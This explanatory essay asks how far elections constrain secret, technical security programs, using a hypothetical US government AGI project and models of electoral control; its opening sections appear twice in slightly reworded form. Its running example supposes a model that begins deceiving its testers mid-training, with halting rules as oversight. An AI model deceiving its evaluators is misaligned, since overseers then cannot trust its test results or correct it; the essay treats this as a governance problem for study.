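# How much elections constrain specialized national security programs

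## Elections, security programs and a possible government AGI project

Electoral accountability is the control voters have over public officials through the power to keep them in office or remove them. Democracies rely on it for decisions about taxes, schools and wars. It is much less clear how much it constrains secret, highly technical security work. The people who do this work do not run for office, voters rarely see it, and few voters could judge it.

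Suppose a government is building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human intellectual work. Halfway through a training run, the weeks or months of computation that produce a new model, tests suggest that the model has begun to deceive its testers. Perhaps a dozen people with security clearances know this. They have about two weeks to decide whether to stop the run and lose months to a foreign rival, or add some safeguards and continue. How could voters influence that decision?

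Voters almost certainly have no influence during those two weeks, because they do not know about the run and none of the dozen will appear on a ballot. But they may have influenced it years earlier, when they chose the president who started the project and the Congress that paid for it. They may also have influence later, if the run goes badly and the public finds out.

### From the ballot to the training run

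Political scientists describe representative government as a chain of delegation. At each link, one person or body hands a task to another and keeps some power to instruct or replace them.

In the United States, the chain begins with the president and Congress. Voters elect the president every four years, and the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate every two. The president nominates the secretary who runs a department, subject to the Senate's approval, and can dismiss that secretary at will. Congress writes the laws that authorize a program, votes its money, usually a year at a time, and oversees the department's work. The secretary puts a program manager in charge, often a career official or a military officer. The program manager recruits researchers, who run the tests and read the results. That makes four handovers between a vote for president and the decision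 to continue a run, or five if the program manager hires a company to do the research.

Each step of delegation weakens control. The person below nearly always knows more about the work than the person above, a difficulty economists call the principal-agent problem. A researcher who thinks an alarming test result is a fluke may not mention it, and a manager worried about next year's budget may soften bad results for the secretary. Instructions also lose precision on the way down. A voter who wants a careful AGI project can only vote for a candidate, who also has positions on taxes and immigration. The president can tell the secretary to put safety first, but somebody much further down still has to decide whether deceptive answers in 3 percent of trials count as unsafe.

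Elections can control a security program only if voters learn that something happened, connect it with someone on the ballot, and care enough to change their vote. The official they elect must then be able to change what the program does.

All of this has to happen in time, and voters have two kinds of control that differ in timing. They can steer a decision through elections before officials make it, or while officials can still reverse it. They can also punish officials by removing them or their party once they know how things turned out.

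The longer a decision stays open, the more likely a federal election is to occur before it is made. Federal elections come about every 730 days. If a decision is equally likely to arise on any day and stays open for *d* days, with *d* no more than 730, the chance of an election in that window is roughly *d*/730. That is about 2 percent for the two-week choice about the training run and 8 percent for a 60-day review. A program that needs money from Congress every year for a decade will pass through five federal elections, and any of them could bring in people who want to end it.

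The calculation leaves out the effect of anticipation. An official who expects to face voters next year may decide differently today, so an election can steer a decision even if nobody votes while the decision is open. This depends on the official believing that voters will find out, which is doubtful for a classified program.

Voting officials out is a weaker safeguard when a mistake is permanent, because it can then protect people only if officials fear it beforehand. A new government can cancel an order for a bad fighter aircraft and recover part of the loss, but if a security-cleared team loses control of a dangerous AI system, removing the president two years later does not restore control.

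### What makes a security program specialized

A specialized national security program here means a government security effort with three features. It is technical, so most voters and legislators lack the training to judge its decisions. Much of it is classified, so even outsiders with the training cannot get the facts. And a small cleared group makes the decisions, so few people can object from inside or warn anyone outside.

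A program can have some of these features without the others. A commando raid is secret and few people decide on it, but anyone can understand what it was for and whether it worked. A large, technically difficult program need not be secret. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) compare the wartime atomic bomb project with the Apollo moon program. Each cost about 0.4 percent of US economic output a year, equivalent to roughly $100 billion today. The military ran the bomb project as a classified effort to build one weapon, while civilians ran Apollo in public, and voters could see on television whether its launches succeeded.

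A small American program has all three features. The White House set it up in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2, 2026, which starts from the premise that advanced AI raises new national security concerns that agencies must handle together. Under the order, AI developers can volunteer to show the government powerful new models early. Heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* explains that the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence service, decides which models are powerful enough to be covered. The NSA, the federal cybersecurity agency and the Treasury are to develop a secret benchmark, which the NSA will then use to test new models. It will share the results with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Because the benchmark is secret, voters will have no way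 to check whether the NSA has set the threshold in the right place.

### Three levels of decision

Voters have some influence over the NSA's testing program as a whole. Decisions about any such program come at three levels, and these decisions differ in how visible they are and how long they remain open to change.

At the broadest level, presidents and Congress decide whether the program exists and how much to spend on it, often in public, and they can revisit those decisions every year. At the next level, senior officials usually write the program's rules, sometimes under a law passed by Congress. These rules set which tests a model must pass, who may halt a run, and what the department must report to Congress and how soon. At the lowest level, specialists apply the rules to particular models from day to day.

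The June 2026 order involves decisions at all three levels. President Trump signed it openly, so any candidate can attack or defend its existence. The length of the government's early look at new models is a rule, and the public could follow some of the argument over it. *The Washington Post* obtained a draft that allowed 90 days. The signed order allows up to 30, according to giga.law's *Trump Signs Executive Order Giving Government Preview of AI Models*. Whether a given model counts as a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence) is an operational question that the NSA will answer in secret.

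Decisions about the training run can move from one level to another, depending on the rules. If no rule covers deceptive test results, the dozen people decide for themselves whether to go on. If a rule instead requires a run to stop when a model deceives its testers in more than one trial in a hundred, and allows only the secretary to restart it, the hardest part of the decision belongs to someone the president can dismiss. Officials also settled part of the decision months earlier, when they wrote the rule and Congress perhaps had a chance to debate it. An election might therefore have influenced the rule, even though it could never have influenced the two-week choice. This works only if the specialists report their test results honestly and someone above them checks.

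### Where the United States stands in December 2026

A government AGI project would be a state-owned or state-directed effort to build AGI. The government might own the laboratory and employ the researchers, or it might take over decisions at a private company. The practical test is whether an official can order a training run to start or stop and expect the laboratory to obey. Grants and committees that coordinate agencies do not give an official that power.

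By this test the United States had no publicly known government AGI project in early December 2026. A secret one is conceivable, though it would need chips, electricity and scarce researchers on a scale that would be hard to hide. The government did have a research funding program, several orders and a task force, and politicians were discussing whether the public should own part of the AI companies.

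The best-known official call for a single project came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which can only advise Congress. In its annual report of November 19, 2024, the commission urged Congress to set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, reported that this was the first of 32 recommendations. The goal was to acquire systems at least as good as people across all cognitive domains. Such a program could well amount to state control, depending on how Congress designed it. Two years later, Congress had not publicly created such a program.

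Chessen and Martell objected to the commission's chosen model. They argued that secret, military and highly centralized development would put power in few hands and feed public suspicion of AI more than anything else would. If the country wanted a giant AGI program, they preferred one modeled on Apollo, with civilian uses, open research and heavy spending on safety. Their main concerns were public trust and competition with China. The choice would also matter for elections, because voters could follow an Apollo-style project before its final result. I would not rely too heavily on the analogy, because a public program can still have classified parts, and the decision about a risky training run might well be made in one of them.

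## Elections, security programs and a possible government AGI project

Electoral accountability is voters' control over public officials through the power to keep them in office or remove them. Democracies rely on it for decisions about taxes, schools and wars. It is much less clear how far it constrains secret, highly technical security work, which is done by people who do not run for office and which voters rarely see and few of them could judge.

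Suppose that a government is building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human intellectual work. Halfway through a training run, the weeks or months of computation that produce a new model, tests suggest that the model has begun to deceive its testers. Perhaps a dozen people with security clearances know this. They have about two weeks to decide whether to stop the run and lose months to a foreign rival, or add some safeguards and continue. How could voters influence that decision?

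Voters almost certainly have no influence over the run during those two weeks. They do not know about it, and none of the dozen people involved will appear on a ballot. But voters may have influenced it years earlier, when they elected the president who started the project and the Congress that paid for it. They may also have influence later, if the run goes badly and the public finds out.

### From the ballot to the training run

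Political scientists describe representative government as a chain of delegation. At each link, one person or body hands a task to another and keeps some power to instruct or replace them.

In the United States, voters elect a president every four years and, every two years, the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. The president nominates the secretary who runs a department, subject to the Senate's approval, and can dismiss that secretary at will. Congress passes the laws that authorize a program, votes its money, usually a year at a time, and oversees the department's work. The secretary puts a program manager in charge, often a career official or a military officer. The program manager recruits researchers, who run the tests and interpret the results. There are therefore four handovers between a vote for president and the decision to continue a run, or five if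 the program manager hires a company to do the research.

Each handover weakens control, partly because the person below nearly always knows more about the work than the person above, a difficulty economists call the principal-agent problem. A researcher who thinks an alarming test result is a fluke may not mention it. A manager worried about next year's budget may play it down to the secretary. Instructions also lose precision on the way down. A voter who wants a careful AGI project can only vote for a candidate, who also has positions on taxes and immigration. The president can tell the secretary to put safety first, but someone much further down still has to decide whether deceptive answers in 3 percent of trials count as unsafe.

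For elections to control a security program, voters have to learn about something the program did, connect it with someone on the ballot, and care enough to change their vote. The official they elect then has to be able to change what the program does.

Elections can exert two kinds of control, which differ in timing. They can steer a decision by changing it before officials make it or while they can still reverse it. They can also punish, when voters remove officials or their party after learning how things turned out.

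The longer a decision stays open, the more likely an election is to fall before it is made. Federal elections come about every 730 days, so if a decision can arise on any day and stays open for *d* days, with *d* no more than 730, the chance of an election in that time is about *d*/730. That is 2 percent for the two-week choice about the training run and 8 percent for a 60-day review. A program that needs money from Congress every year for a decade will pass through five federal elections, and any of them could bring in people who want to end it.

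The calculation leaves out the effect of anticipating an election. An official who expects to face the voters next year may decide differently today, and this counts as steering even though nobody votes while the decision is open. It depends on the official believing that voters will find out, which is a doubtful assumption for a classified program.

Voters' power to punish leaders is less useful when a mistake is permanent. If a department orders a bad fighter aircraft, a new government can cancel the order and recover part of the loss. But if a team with security clearances loses control of a dangerous AI system, removing the president two years later does not bring it back under control. In that case, punishment can protect people only if fear of it makes leaders more careful beforehand.

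### What makes a security program specialized

A specialized national security program is a technical government security effort in which much of the work is classified and a small group with security clearances makes the decisions. Most voters and legislators lack the training to judge those decisions, and outsiders who have the training lack access to the classified facts. Because the group is small, few people could object from inside or warn anyone outside.

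A program can have some of these features without the others. A commando raid is secret and few people decide on it, but anyone can understand what it was for and whether it worked. A large, technically difficult program need not be secret either. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, compare the Apollo moon program with the wartime atomic bomb project. Each took about 0.4 percent of US economic output a year, equivalent to roughly $100 billion today. The bomb project was classified and under military command, but civilians ran Apollo in public, and voters could watch its rockets on television.

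A small American program that began in 2026 has all three features. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2, 2026, starts from the premise that advanced AI raises new national security concerns that agencies must handle together. Under the order, AI developers can volunteer to show the government powerful new models early. According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence service, decides which models are powerful enough to matter. The NSA, the federal cybersecurity agency and the Treasury are to develop a secret benchmark, which the NSA will use to test new models. It will tell developers and researchers the outcome "as appropriate". Because the benchmark is secret, voters will have no way to check whether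 the NSA has set the threshold in the right place.

### Three levels of decision

Voters still have some influence over the testing program as a whole. Decisions about any such program fall into three levels, which differ in how visible the decisions are and how long they stay open.

At the broadest level, presidents and Congress decide whether the program exists and how much to spend on it. They often do this in public, and they can revisit the decision every year. The next level is the program's rules: which tests a model must pass, who has the authority to halt a run, and what the department must report to Congress and how soon. Senior officials usually write these rules, sometimes under an act of Congress. At the lowest level, specialists apply the rules to particular models in daily operations.

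The June 2026 order involves decisions at every level. President Trump signed it openly, so any candidate can attack or defend its existence. The length of the government's early look at new models is a rule, and the public could follow some of the bargaining over it. *The Washington Post* had obtained a draft that allowed 90 days. The signed order allows up to 30, according to giga.law's *Trump Signs Executive Order Giving Government Preview of AI Models*. Whether a given model counts as a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence) is an operational question that the NSA will decide in private.

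A decision can also move from one level to another, which matters a good deal for the training run. If no rule covers deceptive test results, the dozen people decide whether to go on. But if a run must stop when a model deceives its testers in more than one trial in a hundred, and only the secretary may restart it, the hardest part of the decision belongs to someone the president can dismiss. Officials will also have made part of the decision months earlier, when they wrote the rule and Congress perhaps had a chance to debate it. An election that was unlikely to affect the two-week choice might have affected the rule. The rule works only if the specialists report their test results honestly.

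### Where the United States stands in December 2026

A government AGI project would be an effort to build AGI in which the government either owns the laboratory and employs the researchers or takes over the main decisions of a company that remains private. In practice, a project qualifies if an official can order a training run to start or stop and expect the laboratory to obey. Grants and interagency coordinating committees do not by themselves give an official that power.

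By this test the United States had no publicly known government AGI project in early December 2026. A secret one is conceivable, though it would need chips, electricity and scarce researchers on a scale that would be hard to hide.

The clearest official call for a single project came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which can only advise Congress. Its annual report of November 19, 2024, urged Congress to set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, which it defined as systems at least as good as people across all cognitive domains. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, reported that this was the top recommendation of 32. Such a program could well amount to state control, depending on how Congress designed it. Two years later, Congress had not publicly created one.

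Chessen and Martell objected to the commission's choice of model, arguing that secret, military and highly centralized development would put power in few hands and feed public suspicion of AI more than anything else would. If the country wanted a giant AGI program, they preferred one like Apollo, with civilian uses and heavy spending on safety research. An Apollo-style project would also let voters follow some of its progress before the final result. But parts of it might still be classified, and those could easily include the decision about a risky training run.

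The Genesis Mission, the largest of the programs the government has started, is a funding and coordination effort. Trump launched it by executive order on November 24, 2025, to speed up scientific research with AI. The order, reprinted in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* (2025), opens by placing the country in "a race for global technology dominance". The mission brings together 15 federal agencies, industry, universities and the Energy Department's national laboratories, according to the government's site, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*. By July 2026 agencies had committed more than $5 billion to it and picked 278 projects from over 5,000 applications, Stan (2026) reported in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*. That averages about $18 million a project. The total, which is split among many separate teams, is about a twentieth of what an effort on Apollo's scale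 would cost in a single year.

On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, but the order applies the new name to whatever US law already defines as AI. It also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. Trump had held an informal poll of his social media followers, offering a choice between "super" and "superior" intelligence, and "super" won 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*).

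Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it and reports to the president and his chief of staff. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026), as well as the vice president and the Treasury secretary (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The task force does not build AI. Two weeks after the announcement, it was concentrating on how to use existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly (Gold, *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, 2026). The companies had just signed a voluntary accord under which they would largely police their own work.

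DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, points out that the task force's chairman, who heads the intelligence agencies, now leads broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. Those agencies do most of their work in secret. The task force is supposed to consult consumers, religious organizations and public interest groups, so it may be fairly open. If it isn't, more of AI policy could resemble a specialized security program without any new law or any single project.

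Public ownership would go further than any of these measures, and in June 2026 it had support from both the left and the White House. On June 5 Trump said that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, mainly as a way to share the money (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, 2026). OpenAI then reportedly discussed giving the government 5 percent of the company (Abdullahi, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, 2026). Anthropic and the White House had held no such talks by early July (PYMNTS, *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm*, 2026). A 5 percent holding would bring the public some income but, without special voting rights, very little say in how the company is run. Some commentators want the government to take over the companies entirely, as Ackerman urged in October (*We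 Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, 2026). R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues against government control.

Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would give the federal government half of the stock in leading AI companies. Companies with more than $200 million in annual AI sales would hand over the shares as a one-time tax. The shares would go into a public fund run by a seven-member board, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. Sanders wanted control as well as money, and said the voting shares would let the public stop AI developments that would harm people's lives. In June Roll Call described the bill as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress.

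The bill comes closest to state control but would fall slightly short of it. If every share carried one vote, holding half of them would let the board block any resolution that needs a majority, but it would need at least one other shareholder's support to pass its own. Shareholders also normally control a company only indirectly, by electing directors, who hire the executives who manage the researchers. A voter's wishes would pass through the president, the board, the directors and the executives before reaching the researchers, one more step than in a government department.

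## Choosing leaders and punishing them: the two ways elections control policy

Elections can control officials through sanction, the threat of losing office for poor performance, or through selection, the choice of officials whose aims or abilities voters already like. A president who orders an extra safety review for fear that a scandal would lose votes is responding to sanction. If the president orders the same review out of lifelong caution, and voters chose the president partly for that caution, the review is a result of selection. The difference matters most when a program is secret, because sanction depends on voters finding out about poor performance, while a president who is cautious by temperament will be careful even if they never do.

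### Re-election as payment

Barro (1973) built an early mathematical model of sanction in *The Control of Politicians*. In the model, an official gains personally from spending more public money than voters want. For example, a contractor paid an inflated price might return the favor with campaign contributions or a later job. Voters set a spending ceiling and re-elect the official only if spending stays under it.

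The official can take as much as possible this term and lose the election, or hold back and keep the office. Let *M* be the most the official could take in a year, *m* the smaller amount the ceiling allows, *s* the official's salary and *w* the pay in an ordinary job. Holding back costs *M* − *m* a year during this term. If the next term is the official's last, it is worth *M* + *s* − *w* a year more than ordinary work. That reward comes one term later, so the official discounts it by a factor of e^(−*rT*), where *T* is the length of a term in years and *r* is the yearly discount rate. The strictest ceiling the official will still respect makes the cost and the reward equal:

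*M* − *m* = e^(−*rT*) × (*M* + *s* − *w*)

If the salary equals ordinary pay, *m* is 1 − e^(−*rT*) of the maximum. With an illustrative discount rate of 5 percent a year, voters have to tolerate about 10 percent of the maximum when terms last two years, 18 percent when they last four and 26 percent when they last six. If voters insist on less, the official takes the maximum and leaves office. Voters therefore have only partial control, even though in Barro's model they can see exactly what the official spent. *m* is the same however many more terms the official hopes to serve, as long as there is at least one.

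In Ferejohn's (1986) model, *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, voters have trouble judging an official's effort because they see only outcomes, which also depend on luck. The official knows the luck before deciding how hard to work. A year without a terrorist attack may mean that the intelligence services worked well, or that nobody attempted one.

Suppose keeping the office is worth 100 units of effort to the official. The result voters see is effort multiplied by conditions, which are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 (hopeless) and 1 (ideal). If voters demand a result of 80, the official will deliver it only when conditions are 0.8 or better, which happens a fifth of the time, and will otherwise do nothing. Voters then get 16 on average. If they demand only 20, the official delivers four times out of five, and the average is again 16. The best standard is 50, which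 the official meets half the time, for an average of 25. Voters who could see the conditions would demand 100 units of effort every term and get an average result of 50.

The official never does more than the standard requires. In ideal conditions, 50 units of effort are enough to meet it, and the official keeps the other 50. Voters cannot fix this by demanding more, because the official would then give up on meeting the standard more often.

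Secrecy lowers the standard voters can enforce much further. Ferejohn did not model secrecy, but the example can be extended to include it. If voters learn the result only one time in ten, and re-elect the official whenever they hear nothing, then avoiding failure is worth only 10 units of effort to the official. An official facing a standard of 50 would never try to meet it, because doing so would take 50 units even in ideal conditions. Voters do best to cut the standard to 5, which gets them an average of 2.5.

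Gieczewski and Li (2023), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, a comment on Ferejohn's paper, corrected an error in his mathematics. They showed that voters do better by starting strict and becoming more lenient than by keeping the same standard forever, which Ferejohn had concluded was best. An official who expects an easier time later has more reason to keep the job now. Voters' best strategy therefore includes forgiving some failures. In the worked example, the chance of re-election starts at 50 percent and rises toward 68 percent.

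Ferejohn also found that voters lose control of an official if each looks only at their own share of the benefits. The official needs to satisfy only the majority that demands the least, and voters outside it lower their demands to get in, until nobody demands anything. Voters regain control if they agree to judge the official on a common measure, such as national income. Safety from attack is close to a common measure, since a government can hardly protect one voter without protecting the neighbors. But the jobs a security program creates benefit some districts more than others, so a legislator with a missile factory in the district may win votes by supporting a missile that does not work.

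### The final term

The threat of defeat does not constrain an official who is not running again. In Barro's model, an official who plans to retire takes as much as possible. Ferejohn points out that this problem can spread to earlier terms. If voters know that an official's next term will be the last, they expect the official to behave badly in it, so they vote the official out. Knowing this, the official has no reason to behave well in the current term either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier term, back to the first.

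The US Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice, and Donald Trump won in 2016 and 2024. When he signed the June 2026 order on testing AI models, voters therefore had no future presidential election in which to punish him for it. Even a first-term president may escape punishment over a slow program, because a project that takes ten years will produce its results under a later president.

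To encourage good conduct in a politician's last term, Barro suggested a pension that depends on it or a party that rewards it with a later appointment. Ferejohn treated the party itself as the competitor for office, since it outlasts its leaders and can discipline them. A party that hopes to keep the White House has a reason to restrain an outgoing president. But in Ferejohn's model, voters have less control when two parties take turns in power, because a party has less to fear from defeat if it returns to office as soon as the other one fails. Party leaders also need to know about a problem before they can act on it, and those without security clearances may know no more about a classified program than voters do.

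American voters have often given presidents a second term, even when those presidents could not run again. That would make little sense if fear of the next election were the only thing keeping a president's conduct acceptable.

### When the challenger looks worse

*Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* (Fearon 2012, a chapter first printed in 1999) defines accountability in a way that fits the view of elections as sanctions. One person is accountable to another if both understand that the first should act on the second's behalf, and if the second can reward or punish the first for how they do it. But Fearon concluded that voters use elections much more to pick good people than to deter bad behavior.

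He objects to the pure sanction theory because voters may not want to carry out the threat. Ferejohn assumed that all politicians have the same abilities and aims, so voters lose nothing by replacing an official who missed the standard. If candidates differ, punishing the incumbent can leave voters worse off. Suppose voters expect the incumbent to deliver 60 next term and the challenger 55. Removing the incumbent for an old failure would leave them 5 worse off without undoing the failure, and an incumbent who knows this has less reason to fear removal.

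Voters will still remove an incumbent whose failure changes their expectations. If the failure lowers their forecast of the incumbent's performance from 60 to 50, and they expect more than 50 from the challenger, they will elect the challenger to get somebody better. An incumbent who expects this will work hard to look competent. Selection can therefore give incumbents some of the same fear of losing office as sanction does, provided that voters can see the failure.

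### Five conditions for steering a decision

Elections can control a decision only if voters learn of it, blame someone on the ballot for it and care enough to switch their votes. Fear of the voters can influence the decision only if the official also foresees this reaction while the decision can still be changed.

The table compares a legislator's vote on an open tax bill with a decision inside a classified program. The numbers are invented, and each is the chance that a condition holds if the conditions above it hold.

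| Condition | Open tax vote | Classified program decision |
|---|---|---|
| Voters learn of it before they vote | 80% | 10% |
| They blame someone on the ballot | 80% | 50% |
| Enough of them care to switch | 50% | 20% |
| The official foresees this | 90% | 50% |
| The decision can still be changed | 90% | 50% |
| **All five hold** | **26%** | **0.25%** |

On these numbers, fear of voters can influence about one in four tax votes and one in 400 classified decisions. The difference is a hundredfold, although the largest gap on any single condition is eightfold.

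Even if voters were as likely to hear about the program decision as about the tax vote, the total would rise to only 2 percent, a thirteenth of the figure for taxes. Voters would still struggle to work out who was responsible, and most would care more about other things.

Multiplying the top three rows gives a 32 percent chance of electoral trouble over the tax vote and a 1 percent chance over the classified decision. This is a crude measure, because an official can be careful without being sure of discovery. An official who badly wants to stay in office might accept an extra week of testing to avoid a 1 percent risk, but few would give up a lead over a foreign rival to avoid it.

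The chances also depend on what the decision leads to. A disaster is harder to hide than a small mistake, and it makes people care and look for someone to blame. If a decision could clearly kill thousands of people, the chance that voters would learn of a failure might be 90 percent instead of 10. But this deters officials only if they take the possibility of disaster seriously when they decide, and people who approve a risky program usually expect it to work. Fear of blame can also make decisions worse, as when a leader picks the option that looks toughest.

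In the AGI training run example, the president is the one who would fear the voters, but may hear about the alarming tests only after the run has resumed. If the damage is done by then, the last condition fails, and it makes no difference whether the other four hold.

### What legislators do when their voters disagree

Elections should control legislators' recorded votes much more easily than a secret program, since anyone can look the votes up. Matsusaka used these votes to compare the two theories in *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?*, published online in October 2025. In 23 American states, citizens who collect enough signatures can force a referendum on a law the legislature has just passed. The results show how each district voted on the same law as its legislator. Matsusaka compared 4,192 legislators' votes on 33 laws in ten states with the referendum results in their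 districts.

Legislators voted with the majority in their district 66 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Their own ideology was by far the best predictor of how they voted. Their votes matched the district majority 93 percent of the time when their ideology agreed with the majority's view of a law, but 28 percent of the time when it conflicted.

Some legislators who vote against their constituents' views may have misread those views, but that cannot be the whole explanation. In 2000 the Alaska legislature allowed a form of wolf hunting that voters had banned by ballot initiative less than four years earlier. Voters then rejected the new law in 29 of the 40 House districts.

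Matsusaka found almost no sign that legislators in close districts followed their voters more, which we would expect if fear of defeat drove these votes. Going from a tied race to a 40-point margin changed the chance of a matching vote by less than 1 percentage point in one analysis and less than 4 in another. Legislators barred by term limits from running again matched their voters 1 to 3 points less often, a difference that could easily be chance. Legislators matched their voters 17 points more often on laws that made the front page of the state's main newspaper than on laws it ignored. But that gap shrank to about 5 points, and was no longer statistically significant, once Matsusaka accounted for differences between individual legislators.

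Even when a typical legislator's ideology opposed a law, the estimated chance of voting for it rose from 20 to 50 percent as support in the district rose from 40 to 60 percent. This could be because legislators feared the voters or because they shared the local view on that issue.

Other researchers have tested whether voters punish representatives who vote against their views. In *Congressional Representation*, Ansolabehere and Kuriwaki linked representatives' votes on 44 bills between 2006 and 2018 to what constituents believed about those votes and how they rated their representative. Matsusaka lists this study with three others, one of them on British members of Parliament. He concludes that such work typically finds that representatives do lose some electoral support when they vote against their constituents, but too little to give them a strong incentive to vote as constituents want.

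Individual voters react when they learn how their representatives have voted. In a survey experiment, Nickerson (2019) told some people how often their member of Congress had voted the way they wanted, and this changed how they rated the member. In a divided district, such reactions can largely cancel out. Suppose a vote displeases 55 percent of constituents, making each 5 percentage points less likely to support the legislator, and pleases the other 45 percent, making each 5 points more likely. The legislator loses only half a percentage point of the total vote.

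These results carry over to security policy only in part. Citizens had challenged every law in Matsusaka's sample, so legislators probably agree with their voters more often on ordinary laws. They agreed 80 percent of the time on the laws that survived their referendum. Matsusaka also measured positions on bills, and re-election may matter more for other behavior. He cites evidence that it affects how often legislators turn up and how many bills they sponsor. A president also answers for wars and attacks, which voters notice far more than a vote in a state legislature.

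Secrecy, however, should make sanction weaker than it was in the statehouses. If fear of the voters hardly shows in legislators' public votes, it probably affects secret decisions even less, unless officials expect a failure too large to hide.

### Choosing an outlook

Choosing leaders controls secret programs better than punishing them does. A cautious president is still cautious in a final term, in secret, and with two weeks to decide. Voters pick someone with a general outlook, who then applies it to whatever comes up, including decisions voters don't know about.

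Choosing leaders by their outlook works when outlook predicts views on specific policies well. In Matsusaka's data, legislators shared their district's usual political leaning 88 percent of the time. When they voted against the majority in their district, it was mostly because they kept to that leaning on a law where voters departed from it, as when Republican districts favored a minimum wage.

Most technical questions about AI have no obvious conservative or progressive answer. It is hard to predict from a voter's general politics whether they would want a training run stopped when 1 percent of a model's answers are deceptive, or only at 3 percent. Some larger questions also cut across party lines. In June 2026, both Bernie Sanders and Trump wanted the public to own part of the leading AI companies. Someone who chooses a president because of tax policy may therefore be choosing almost at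 random on AI safety.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a president from one party would want to stop the troubled training run 60 percent of the time, and a president from the other party 50 percent. Electing the more cautious party adds 10 percentage points. But the president's wishes have to pass through four handovers before they reach the researchers, and if each preserves four-fifths of the difference, only about 4 points are left. A candidate who had made AI safety a central cause might want to stop the run 90 percent of the time. Electing that candidate over a rival at 50 percent would add 40 points at the president's level and about 16 at the researchers' level. A president can preserve more of the difference by appointing people who share the same outlook and by writing it into rules that last.

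Voters also need a way to discover that they chose badly. *Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025) models elections in which some officials always work hard and others are opportunists who may not. Voters watch how the incumbent performs and decide whether to keep them. Good results are always possible in the long run. Where incentives are weak, elections never fully discipline the opportunists, and good results come mostly from selecting officials who always work hard. In a classified program, however, voters can't see performance in this way. A careful official and a reckless one may look identical for years, so voters have no reason to keep one and remove the other. Good results in the long run also help little if the first serious mistake can't be undone.

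Even when voters change their minds, selecting new leaders takes time. Matsusaka notes that if elections mainly select people with fixed views, large changes in policy have to wait for new people. He cites research that found this pattern in energy policy after fracking, a new way of extracting oil and gas. If Americans decide in 2027 that they want a more cautious approach to AGI, they can replace the House and the president in November 2028, but the new president won't take office until January 2029. Until then, any government training run will take place under a president they chose in 2024, mostly for other reasons.

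## What voters know about security programs

Voters can't choose a president for being careful with AI, or punish one for being reckless, unless they know something about what presidents do with it. Surveys largely show that voters know little, though not that they know too little to steer anything so technical. People who know little can often rely on the judgment of those who know more, but this is much harder when a program is secret.

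### Why it rarely pays to study policy

*An Economic Theory of Democracy* (Downs, 1957) explains why sensible people may choose not to learn about politics, a choice now called rational ignorance. Learning takes time, and its main practical benefit is a better vote, which changes the outcome only if a single vote decides the election.

Suppose one vote has a one in 60 million chance of deciding an election, and the better candidate's policies would be worth $10,000 to a particular voter. If a few evenings of reading make the voter 10 percentage points more likely to pick that candidate, the reading is worth about a six-hundredth of a cent.

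The same reading is worth far more to a voter who cares about other people. If the better policies are worth $1,000 to each of 340 million Americans, the reading is worth about $570, which may justify a few evenings. But if the choice depends on a classified program, and reading what is public raises the chance of choosing well by only a tenth of a percentage point, the value falls to less than $6. Secrecy then leaves even this voter with little reason to study.

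Boskin and Rivers (2024), in *Policy Knowledge in the Public*, consider voters' thin knowledge of policy partly inevitable. The fullest measurements come from Delli Carpini (2005), in *An Overview of the State of Citizens' Knowledge About Politics*, which draws on his earlier work with Scott Keeter. The two collected more than 2,000 factual questions that American surveys had asked over about 50 years. Only four in ten of the questions drew correct answers from a majority of respondents, and one in four drew them from fewer than a quarter. Most people knew what a veto was but not how much of the federal budget went to defense.

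Americans averaged about 50 percent on a 50-question quiz. The best-informed 30 percent answered more than 70 percent of the questions correctly, while the least-informed 30 percent answered 25 percent correctly. Overall levels of knowledge had barely changed in half a century, even though far more people had been to college.

Public knowledge of security issues is similarly patchy. In 1986, soon after a widely covered summit between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, most Americans could not name the leader of the Soviet Union. In a 1994 survey, 37 percent of Americans missed all five questions about world affairs, the highest share among the seven countries Delli Carpini compares. In July, YouGov (2026) found that only 77 percent of Americans could identify the United States as having nuclear weapons, while 67 percent could identify China and 33 percent France.

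### What people had heard about the NSA and AI

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, that showed the agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. In a poll taken in the first few days (Pew Research Center, 2013), about 27 percent of respondents said they were following the story very closely, and 35 percent said not at all closely.

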